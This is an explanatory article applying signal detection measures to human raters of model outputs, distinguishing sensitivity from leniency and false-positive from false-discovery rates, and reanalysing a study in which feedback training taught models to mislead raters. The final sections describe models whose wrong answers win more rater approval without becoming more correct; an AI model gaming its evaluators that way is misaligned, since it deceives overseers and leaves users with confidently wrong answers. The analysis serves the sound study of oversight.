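# Signal detection measures of how often human raters approve incorrect model outputs

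## What do sensitivity and leniency mean for someone judging model outputs?

Feedback training means training a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters read samples of the model's answers and either score each one or say which of two they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those verdicts to predict how raters would score answers they haven't read. Then they adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. In the plain version, the truth of an answer affects training only through the raters' verdicts, so a wrong answer that they approve gets the same reward as a right one.

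It matters why raters approve wrong answers as well as how often. A rater who lacks sensitivity may approve a faulty proof because it looks like a sound one to her. A lenient rater may notice that something is off but approve the proof anyway, because he requires little of an answer. If raters approve more wrong answers after a model has gone through feedback training, the cause could therefore be lower sensitivity or greater leniency. Stricter instructions may be enough to correct leniency, but they will do little for a rater who cannot tell faulty proofs from sound ones.

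Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate sensitivity from leniency. According to the entry in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, its modern form dates from the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychophysicists (who study how physical stimuli turn into sensations) developed it at about the same time. The root idea goes back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so someone who compares an 18-gram weight with a 20-gram one will sometimes actually feel the lighter one as heavier. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a widely used guide to the formulas, apply the theory to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart, and someone judging model outputs must likewise tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

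### Four outcomes and two rates

To score a rater, an experimenter needs outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, such as arithmetic with a known answer or code that passes or fails a set of tests. This known verdict is the gold label. Comparing it with the rater's decision gives four possible outcomes.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Hit | Miss |
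| **Output is incorrect** | False positive | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves. The other two cells of the table follow from these rates, since a rater who approves 80% of the correct outputs rejects the other 20%. H and F are each calculated within a row of the table. The false-discovery rate, the share of approved outputs that are incorrect, is calculated within a column, and it depends on how many of the outputs were incorrect before the rater judged them.

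An experiment has to include both cases where "yes" is the right answer and cases where it is wrong. OECS describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. The score is perfect but worthless, because someone who remembered nothing could match it by always saying yes. Experiments with AI can also lack one kind of case. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, an AI that labelled heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the participants' final classifications were right 58% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers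 and the AI was always wrong, they must have gone along with a wrong recommendation in the other 42% of cases.

That 42% is a worrying false-positive rate, but it has no matching hit rate because the last block contained no correct recommendations to approve. The figure could therefore come from physicians who could not tell good advice from bad, or from physicians who could but deferred to a system with an advertised accuracy of 96%.

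### From an impression to d′ and c

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of correctness, which varies in strength and which nobody can observe directly. A familiar fact or a tidy derivation strengthens the impression, and a step that does not follow weakens it.

The correct outputs in a test make different impressions on a rater, because some are clumsy and others are clear. The theory assumes that these impressions follow a bell curve. Impressions of the incorrect outputs follow a second bell curve, which is centred lower if the rater can tell the two kinds apart at all. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that both curves have the same width, which is often not true of real data. The curves overlap because some polished wrong answers look as good as some awkward right ones.

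The rater then needs a threshold, and approves only outputs whose impression lies above it. This threshold turns a graded impression into a yes-or-no decision. On this account, a rater who approves a wrong answer does so because it seemed good enough, not at random.

The function z links the observed rates to the hidden bell curves. It converts the share of a curve above the threshold into the threshold's distance below the curve's centre, measured in standard deviations. If half of the curve lies above the threshold, the threshold is at the centre, and z(0.50) = 0. If 84% lies above it, the threshold is about one standard deviation below the centre, and z(0.84) ≈ 1. If only 16% lies above it, the threshold is about one standard deviation above the centre, and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The function is qnorm in R and NORM.S.INV in Excel.

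Write t for the threshold, m₁ for the centre of the curve of correct outputs and m₀ for the centre of the curve of incorrect ones, all in standard deviations. Then

z(H) = m₁ − t and z(F) = m₀ − t.

Subtract the second from the first and the threshold drops out. What remains is the distance between the curves, which is sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = m₁ − m₀.

Take the average of the two instead, reverse its sign, and the result is the criterion, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

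c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = t − ½(m₁ + m₀).

A rater with c = 0 has set the approval threshold midway between the distributions for correct and incorrect outputs. A negative c means the rater is lenient, because the threshold is below the midpoint and the rater approves outputs on weaker evidence that they are correct. A positive c means the rater is strict. In a leniency shift, c falls while d′ stays the same, and the rater approves more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs.

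A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the rater approves correct and incorrect outputs equally often. The value can also be negative. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a teaching page, gives the example of a construction worker who sues over deafness and takes a hearing test. He reports a sound on 50% of the silent trials and 10% of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would have reported sounds equally often on both kinds of trial, so the worker is probably faking. A rater of model outputs could have a negative d′ without acting in bad faith, if the wrong answers in the test were more convincing than the right ones.

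The criterion, c, is a distance from the midpoint, so it falls if the rater lowers the threshold. It falls just as far if the threshold stays where it is and every output, right or wrong, becomes more convincing by the same amount. A drop in c therefore shows that outputs are approved more easily, but not that the rater changed. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, their work on when language models decide to act. They point out that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the mix of examples in one benchmark, and that different benchmarks share no common zero.

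The best setting for c depends on the task and need not be 0. Someone who checks drug dosages has good reason to be strict, while someone who sifts story ideas for a second look can be lenient. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which models people working with an automated classifier, takes the best threshold for a person working alone to be the one that maximises the expected payoff. It expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more probable an impression of exactly that strength is under one curve than under the other. When the curves have equal width, ln β = c × d′, so readers can calculate c from a study that reports β and d′.

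### Three raters

Suppose three people each judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. Rater A approves 80 of the correct ones and 40 of the incorrect ones. Rater B approves 60 and 20, and rater C approves 60 and 40.

| Rater | H | F | Share of all outputs approved | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
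| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference, which is the distance between the curves, is 1.09. Half their sum with the sign reversed, which is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint, is −0.29. For B, the two values are 0.25 and −0.84, so the distance is still 1.09 but the threshold is at 0.29, equally far on the other side of the midpoint. A and B are therefore equally good at telling right from wrong, but A is lenient and B is strict.

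Someone judging model outputs needs both F and H to tell whether raters have become less sensitive or more lenient. Suppose B's figures come from a test with outputs of an untrained model, and after feedback training F has doubled from 20% to 40%. If H has also risen from 60% to 80%, the figures now match A's, so sensitivity is unchanged and the criterion has shifted by 0.59 standard deviations toward leniency. If H has stayed at 60%, the figures match C's, and sensitivity has fallen by more than half. The criterion has also dropped in this second case, from 0.29 to zero, so a real change can involve both sensitivity and leniency.

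The overall share of approvals is also a poor guide to sensitivity. It differs by 20 percentage points between A and B, although their sensitivity is identical. It is also the same for A as for a rater who approves 60% of outputs at random and so has a d′ of zero.

Accuracy gives A and B the same 70%, which hides the difference that would decide what to do about them, although it uses both rows of the table and ranks C below the other two. Dong and colleagues report a similar pair of language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark that tests how well a model decides when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

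Accuracy can also suggest a difference in ability where there is none. OECS compares two participants in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new items. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d′ of about 2, but their accuracies are 84% and 74%. The second participant says yes more readily, with a criterion of about −1, and a threshold that far from the midpoint lowers accuracy on a balanced test.

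### The ROC curve, and rates of zero or one

A single pair of rates describes a rater at one threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. It runs from the corner where the rater approves nothing to the corner where the rater approves everything, and it bows further upwards for a more sensitive rater. A and B are two points on the same curve. C lies directly below A, with the same false-positive rate but a lower hit rate, on a flatter curve that neither A nor B could reach by changing how strict they are.

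The area under this curve, the AUC, measures sensitivity without depending on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output makes a stronger impression on the rater than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. When the bell curves have equal width, the AUC equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′ divided by the square root of 2. The AUC is 0.78 for A and B and 0.64 for C.

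Those figures depend on the equal-width assumption, because one point cannot determine the shape of a curve. To see the shape, an experimenter has to collect more points. One method is to test the same people several times with instructions to be strict, neutral or lenient. Another, which takes less effort, is to ask for confidence on a six-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" and treat each of the five boundaries between neighbouring answers as a separate threshold. According to OECS, the area under the measured curve is often more robust than d′ for applied work, because it hardly depends on the shape of the underlying distributions.

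If a rater approves every correct output or rejects every incorrect one, the hit rate is 1 or the false positive rate is 0, and z of either is infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to the number of correct outputs and to the number of incorrect ones, before dividing. With it, a rater who approves all 25 correct outputs gets a hit rate of 25.5/26, or 0.981. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* used this correction in its perception experiment. OECS instead recommends adjusting only rates of 0 or 1, as if the rater had made half an error, which gives 24.5/25, or 0.98, though the choice between the two methods seldom matters.

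The length of the test matters far more. A rater who rejects all of ten incorrect outputs gets a corrected F of 0.5/11, about 0.045, with a z of −1.69. One who rejects all of a hundred gets 0.5/101, about 0.005, with a z of −2.58. Neither rater approved an incorrect output, but the longer test adds about 0.9 to d′. When many raters have extreme rates, the d′ values reflect the number of trials as much as the raters themselves. OECS attributes such rates to a fault in the procedure, with a task that was too easy or too short.

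### When the error is the signal

In signal detection theory, an observer tries to detect a "signal", which has to be defined. From here on, the signal is a correct output, so a hit means approving a correct output, and leniency gives a negative c. Researchers who study human oversight of AI tend to treat an incorrect output as the signal instead.

The main proposal to treat oversight this way comes from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, and they argue that this oversight can reduce risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors. Signal detection theory lets researchers examine whether any feature of the task, the system or the person changes how well people detect errors or how readily they report them. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs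 as errors along with inaccurate ones, and they point out that this requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The gold label therefore depends partly on which standard researchers choose.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, asks how that can work when the machine is usually right. If an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors manage 80%, how often will the doctors recognise the AI's errors? In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build the same idea into a broader framework, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. They trace that idea to earlier work on automation as well as to Langer and colleagues. Both sources concern people who supervise systems in use. Raters in feedback training make the same kind of judgment,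 but their mistakes have wider effects because each wrong approval can shape what the model learns to produce.

If a study treats the error as the signal, rejecting an incorrect output is a hit, and approving one is a miss instead of a false positive. The new hit rate is 1 − F and the new false-positive rate is 1 − H. Sensitivity stays the same, and the criterion keeps its size but changes sign. Rater A, who approves 80% of correct and 40% of incorrect outputs, would have a hit rate of 0.60, a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a c of +0.29 in such a study. These are B's figures in the table above, so a reader who overlooks the convention will mistake the most lenient of the three raters for the strictest.

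Some experiments use a third signal, which is a property of the task rather than of the AI's output. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words, with or without help from an AI. The AI's recommendations lowered the criterion, with no significant change in accuracy or d′. Because the signal was the presence of the theme, a lower criterion means that people were more willing to say the theme was present, whatever the AI advised. Someone who deferred to the AI's advice that a theme was absent would have come out as stricter.

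Studies that define the signal the same way can still give c opposite signs. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* defines c without the minus, so leniency is positive. OECS uses both conventions. The lenient participant in its main example has a criterion of −1, but a later table gives +0.90 to someone with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.40, who is also lenient. WISE uses the word "criterion" for −z(F), the distance of the threshold from the centre of the lower curve. It lists values of 0.71 and 0.25 for two observers whose c, by the formula above, would be −0.10 and −0.33. When a study reports H and F, recomputing c is safer than trusting the label.

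## How does the false-positive rate differ from the share of approvals that are wrong?

People who use approved outputs usually want the false-discovery rate, which is the share of approvals that are wrong. Unlike the false-positive rate F, this rate depends on the base rate p, the share of judged outputs that are correct.

### From H, F and p to the other two rates

Suppose raters judge N outputs, of which pN are correct and (1 − p)N are incorrect. They approve pHN of the correct ones and (1 − p)FN of the incorrect ones. Divide the incorrect approvals by all approvals, and N cancels:

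false-discovery rate = (1 − p)F / [(1 − p)F + pH].

The overall error rate is the share of all verdicts that are mistaken. It adds the correct outputs that raters reject to the incorrect ones that they approve:

overall error rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F.

The false-discovery rate is easier to reason about as a ratio of wrong approvals to right ones. This ratio equals (1 − p)/p multiplied by F/H. The first factor is the number of wrong answers the model gives for each right one, and the second is the rate at which raters approve wrong answers divided by the rate at which they approve right ones. A low false-discovery rate can come from either factor, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

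The table shows how raters would judge 1,000 outputs if they approved 65% of correct outputs (H = 0.65) and 47% of incorrect ones (F = 0.47). The outputs come first from a model that is right half the time and then from one that is right 90% of the time. In the last two rows, F rises to 0.70 and H stays the same.

| F | p | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | False-discovery rate | Overall error rate |
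|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.5 | 325 | 235 | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| 0.47 | 0.9 | 585 | 47 | 7.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 325 | 350 | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 585 | 70 | 10.7% | 38.5% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of approvals that are wrong drops from 42% to 11%, even though raters catch only 30% of the model's errors, down from 53%. The share drops because the model improves from 50% to 90% correct. A much smaller improvement would be enough to hide the raters' decline, since with F at 0.70, a base rate of 60% brings the false-discovery rate back to 42%.

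In the last row, F is higher than H, so raters are more likely to approve an incorrect output than a correct one, and d′ is slightly negative, at −0.14. Without raters, 10% of the outputs would be wrong, but 11% of the approved ones are. The 89% accuracy of approved answers is therefore due entirely to the model, though a user who sees that figure may credit the raters.

The false-discovery rate is still the right number for that user, because it gives the chance that the approved answer on the screen is wrong. But it can't be used to grade the raters. A researcher who studies raters needs F along with H, because adding more correct outputs to the test doesn't by itself change either one.

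The overall error rate matters most to a developer who trains a reward model on both approvals and rejections, because wrong labels of either kind can harm training. In the second row of the table, raters mislabel 362 of the 1,000 outputs, including 315 correct outputs that they reject. They reject only 368 outputs in total, so most of their rejections are wrong. A developer with the budget to recheck a few hundred labels should start with the rejected outputs. A developer who discards those and trains only on approved outputs needs the false-discovery rate, as the user does.

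However, a low overall error rate doesn't prove that raters are careful. When 90% of outputs are correct, someone who approves everything without reading it is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 36% for the raters in the table. A reward model trained on that person's verdicts would learn nothing about the difference between right and wrong answers.

### How denominators go missing

A much-quoted but now dated example concerns GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then showed some of these questions to 12 people with programming experience, all but one of them students. Each question came with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human. Participants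 rated both answers for correctness and could search the web and run the code. According to the abstract, they "overlooked the misinformation in the ChatGPT answers 39% of the time".

The 39% figure is a false-positive rate. According to the body of the paper, participants failed to identify 39.34% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers. Without that detail, a reader could also take the figure as a share of all the answers or of the answers that participants accepted.

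The 39% false-positive rate cannot be converted into a false-discovery rate (the share of approvals that are wrong) without a hit rate (the share of correct answers that raters approve), which Kabir and colleagues do not report. If the hit rate were 80%, the same 39% false-positive rate would produce different false-discovery rates depending on how many answers were wrong. ChatGPT answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly, and with that mix 45% of approved answers would be wrong. The share would be 35% with the mix of right and wrong answers in the full set of 517, and 5% with a model that is right 90% of the time.

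The paper also gives a figure whose denominator is approvals, or something close to them. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of their choices, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Much of that 77% comes from the choice of questions rather than the participants' judgment, because someone who picked at random from the eight ChatGPT answers would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time.

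Coverage of the study repeated these figures with denominators missing or changed. Quartz repeated the 39% in the abstract's words. OECD's *Purdue Study* (2024), an AI-generated summary in its monitor of AI incidents, changed 35% of choices to "about one-third of developers". The same summary lists "misinterpreted context 54%" alongside the 52% of answers that were wrong, as if both were shares of all 517 answers. The 54% is a share of the wrong answers, or about 28% of the total. It can't be a share of all answers, because an answer that misunderstands the question counts as wrong, and only 52% were wrong. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* says people preferred ChatGPT 39.34% of the time, while the conference version of the paper gives 34.82%. ITPro's figure may come from an earlier draft.

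Even careful authors can word a false-positive rate as if it were a share of all trials. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot argue for the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first experiment, participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. If following an answer counts as approving it, these are the hit rate (H) and the false-positive rate (F), and Shaw and Nave label both clearly. But they later write that participants followed faulty recommendations "on roughly four out of five chat-engaged trials", which, out of context, means 80% of all consultations. The true figure is about 39%, because the chatbot was right in roughly half of them.

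### Percent and percentage points

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' verdicts on a model's outputs before and after feedback training. The abstract reports that the false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and 18.3% on programming problems. These are increases in percentage points, though they could be misread as relative increases. The body of the paper shows the rate rising from 41.0% to 65.1% on the first task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the second.

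The relative increases are far larger, at 59% for the text questions and 62% for the programming problems, although the text questions have the larger increase in percentage points. A reader who takes the abstract's 24.1% as a relative increase would calculate a rise from 41.0% to only 51%, missing more than half of the change. The body of the paper avoids this ambiguity by giving both the starting and final rates.

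### Test mixes quoted as everyday rates

Researchers often choose the mix of correct and incorrect outputs in a test because a random sample may contain too few incorrect ones to estimate F. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 outputs contains only about ten incorrect ones, while a balanced sample contains 50. But when researchers choose the mix, any rate that depends on p describes only the test.

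In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, and about 46% of the answers that participants followed were wrong. This share depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, so 46% is not an estimate for everyday chatbot use. With the same H and F, the share would be 9% for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and under 1% for one that is right 99% of the time.

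The 52% figure from Kabir and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. Quartz reported that ChatGPT answers programming questions incorrectly 52% of the time, but that rate depends on the mix of questions, and the 517 in the study were not a random sample of what programmers ask. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of popular, average and rarely viewed questions, and roughly equal numbers from before and after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT got 45% of the popular questions wrong and 58% of the rarely viewed ones. It got 58% of the newer questions wrong and 47% of the older ones.

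Putting a realistic p into the formula is usually a good fix, but it assumes that H and F stay the same when the setting changes. They may not, because a better model's errors could be harder to spot and raters may behave differently when errors are rare.

### What a report should state

The four cell counts are the most useful data a study can publish, because readers can use them to compute every rate in this section, along with d′ and c. In the first row of the table above, raters approved 325 correct outputs and rejected 175, and they approved 235 incorrect outputs and rejected 265.

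Reporting counts also makes some problems easier to spot than reporting only percentages. Kabir and colleagues collected 56 ratings of ChatGPT answers, each paired with a rating of a human answer. They report that 34.82% of choices went to ChatGPT, but that would be 19.5 of the 56 choices. The 39.34% figure can't be a simple share of the wrong answers among those 56 either, because no fraction with a denominator below 61 rounds to it. Perhaps the researchers averaged the participants' individual percentages, or counted in some other way. Reporting the four underlying counts would have resolved the discrepancies.

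They would also have shown how little data there was. If each of the eight questions received the same number of ratings, about 35 of the 56 ratings were of wrong answers. Even if those ratings had been independent, a false-positive rate near 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 56%.

Where a study omits the counts but gives p, F and the overall share of approvals, A, a reader can still recover the hit rate:

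H = [A − (1 − p)F] / p.

In the first row of the table, A is 56%, so H = (0.56 − 0.235)/0.5 = 0.65. The calculation is valid only if all three numbers come from the same set of outputs.

When people must supply their own answer, a study also has to define what counts as rejecting the model's wrong answer. Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. If the paper had reported only the 19.7%, readers would have counted the 7.1% as approvals and put the false-positive rate at about 80%.

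Researchers should report the base rate next to the counts and say whether they set it or observed it. If they intend the result to guide practice, they should also give their best estimate of the base rate in actual use.

Finally, a report should explain how outputs got into the test, because selection can change H and F. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to consult the chatbot, and did so on 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. They followed the wrong answer in 79.8% of those consultations, but on only 42% of all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot. People who trusted AI more also consulted it more, so the higher figure gives extra weight to the people most inclined to follow it.

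Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions that both versions of the model got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two outcomes, and 50 that only one version got right. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate correctness, approval and overall error for an ordinary mix of questions. Their false-positive rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it describes a narrower set of outputs than the other three figures.

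## Does feedback training lower raters' sensitivity or make them more lenient?

If the false-positive rate rises after feedback training, a matching rise in the hit rate suggests that raters became more lenient, while a level or falling hit rate suggests that they became less sensitive. The main evidence comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They report four measures for each model: the share of outputs that are correct, the share that raters approve, the overall error rate and the false-positive rate. They don't report the hit rate, but these measures are nearly enough to calculate it.

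### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues expected feedback training to widen the gap between how correct a model's answers look and how correct they are. If raters working under time limits tend to approve confident or long-winded answers, the reward will favour those answers too, and a model trained to raise its reward may learn to mislead the raters. Approval should then rise more than correctness, and raters should make more mistakes.

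The experiment used two kinds of task. The text questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues kept only two of the four options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage in that time, so they probably relied heavily on the argument. The gold labels came from panels of three to five people with no time limit.

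The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes per program. They could write their own test cases and run the code, but the interface stopped them from copying it into a chatbot.

Both starting models were small even for 2024. One was Llama-2-7B, which Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned to imitate existing answers and arguments, and the other was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which they fine-tuned on the reference solutions to APPS. Feedback training then took three forms:

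- In the task-specific arm, the text model's reward came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
- In the general arm, the text model's reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two models and say which reply is better.
- In the programming arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest of the APPS tests for its problem.

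The programming reward uses no human verdicts because there were too few to train a reward model. It relies instead on each program's two easiest tests, to mimic raters in a pilot who had relied on two or three simple test cases per program. The reward matched raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's. Raters' verdicts correlated less strongly with true correctness (0.49) than with this reward.

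Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers to judge text answers and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs. After ten practice items, they kept 35 of the freelancers and ten of the students. Among the text raters, they dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. Agreeing blindly is an extreme form of leniency, so the screening left a stricter group than the original one. A company that screens its raters less carefully should expect more leniency than this experiment found.

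The payments gave raters no reason to be lenient, because a correct rejection paid as much as a correct approval. Text raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programming raters earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

Raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after feedback training, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only 75% or 100% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. This convention lowers both H and F, which makes raters look stricter. It lowers H because an "unsure" answer about a correct output is scored as a miss.

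### What changed after training

The table gives the published false-positive and overall error rates before and after feedback training, and the change in approval in percentage points.

| | Task-specific arm | General arm | Programming arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
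| Share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any arm. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points in the general arm, while approval rose by 9.4 points.

Lower effort does not explain the extra mistakes. Text raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programming raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

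Wen and colleagues conclude that feedback training weakened raters' ability to evaluate. The rise in F can't establish this, because leniency also raises F. The error rate is better evidence, since it also counts correct outputs that raters reject. But leniency can also raise the error rate when most outputs are wrong, as most of the programs were in this case.

The false-positive rate covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison. Wen and colleagues restricted it this way so that the trained model could not look more misleading just because it failed on different questions. The approval and error figures are estimates for an ordinary mix, based on all 250 questions.

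### Working out the missing hits

Wen and colleagues do not report the hit rates, d′ values and criteria that follow. They are reconstructions from the published figures.

Write A for the share of all outputs that raters approve and E for the overall error rate. With p as the base rate,

A = pH + (1 − p)F

E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F.

Subtracting E from A removes the incorrect approvals and leaves 2pH − p. Adding the two gives p + 2(1 − p)F. As shares of all outputs, then,

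correct approvals = pH = (A − E + p)/2

false approvals = (1 − p)F = (A + E − p)/2.

The same formulas apply to changes, so we don't need the levels of A. In the task-specific arm, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. Correct approvals changed by (6.0 − 15.6)/2 = −4.8 points, plus half of any change in p. False approvals changed by (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = +10.8 points, minus half of any change in p.

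| Arm | Change in correct approvals | Change in false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | −4.8 points, plus half the change in p | +10.8 points, minus half the change in p |
| General | +1.0 points, plus half the change in p | +8.4 points, minus half the change in p |
| Programming | about 0, plus half the change in p | +14.4 points, minus half the change in p |

The change in p is known for the general arm, where p fell by 1.8 points. Accounting for that fall, raters approved 93 more wrong answers and one more right answer per 1,000 answers after training.

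The other two arms look similar or worse. If correctness stayed level, raters approved about 144 more wrong programs per 1,000 and no more right ones, and in the task-specific arm they approved 108 more wrong answers and 48 fewer right ones. Correctness in that arm would have had to rise by 9.6 points to keep correct approvals from falling, far more than the small change Wen and colleagues describe.

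In a pure leniency shift, the added approvals would have included many correct outputs. Instead, nearly all of them went to incorrect ones.

### Estimates of d′ and c

Calculating d′ and c also requires the levels of p. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a re-examination that found faults in the training code, puts correctness in the general arm at about 52% before training and 50% after. It also measured correctness at 35% for the starting programming model, which it describes as similar to the original result. The task-specific arm used the same starting text model as the general arm, so 52% is a reasonable starting figure there too. The estimates below assume that correctness stayed level in the task-specific and programming arms.

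With p, E and F known, the hit rate follows:

H = 1 − [E − (1 − p)F]/p.

In the general arm before training, 48% of outputs were incorrect and raters approved 46.7% of those, so false approvals were 22.4% of all outputs. Raters' overall error rate was 40.8%, so the other 18.4% of outputs they misjudged were correct answers they rejected. Since 52% of outputs were correct, raters rejected about 35% of the correct ones, and H was 0.65. The same calculation after training gives an H of 0.74.

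But these two hit rates don't fit the reported approvals. They imply that approval rose 16 points, from 56% to 72%, while the reported rise is 9.4 points. This is likely because the figures come from different sets of questions. If false approvals rose by 9.3% of all outputs and about half of the outputs were wrong, F rose by about 17 points across the full mix, compared with 23.5 points on questions that both versions got wrong. In the task-specific arm, the two figures are closer, with an implied rise of 22.5 points across the full mix and a reported rise of 24.1. In the programming arm, the implied rise of 22 points is larger than the reported 18.3.

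There are three ways to handle the mismatch:

- trust both reported values of F and ignore the approval figures;
- trust F before training and use the changes in approval and error to work forwards;
- trust F after training and work backwards.

The table gives the range of results from all three.

| Arm | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, before | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.36 | +0.01 to +0.05 |
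| Task-specific, after | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.64 to 0.65 | −0.45 to −0.44 | −0.16 to −0.12 |
| General, before | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.32 to −0.15 |
| General, after | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.10 | −0.58 to −0.40 |
| Programming, before | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.86 to 0.94 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| Programming, after | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.35 | −0.22 to −0.08 |

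Sensitivity fell in every arm, whichever method is used. Programming raters lost about two-thirds of their sensitivity. Before training, they would have found a randomly chosen correct program more convincing than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three times in four, compared with at most six times in ten afterwards. Text raters were only a little better than chance to begin with, so they had much less sensitivity to lose. In the general arm, they lost more than three-quarters of it.

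The three methods give similar values of d′ in the text arms, although their estimates of H and F differ. When half of the outputs are correct, H − F = 1 − 2E, so the error rate alone determines the gap between the two rates. The gap shrank from about 18 points to 4 in the general arm and went from 14 points to −17 in the task-specific arm.

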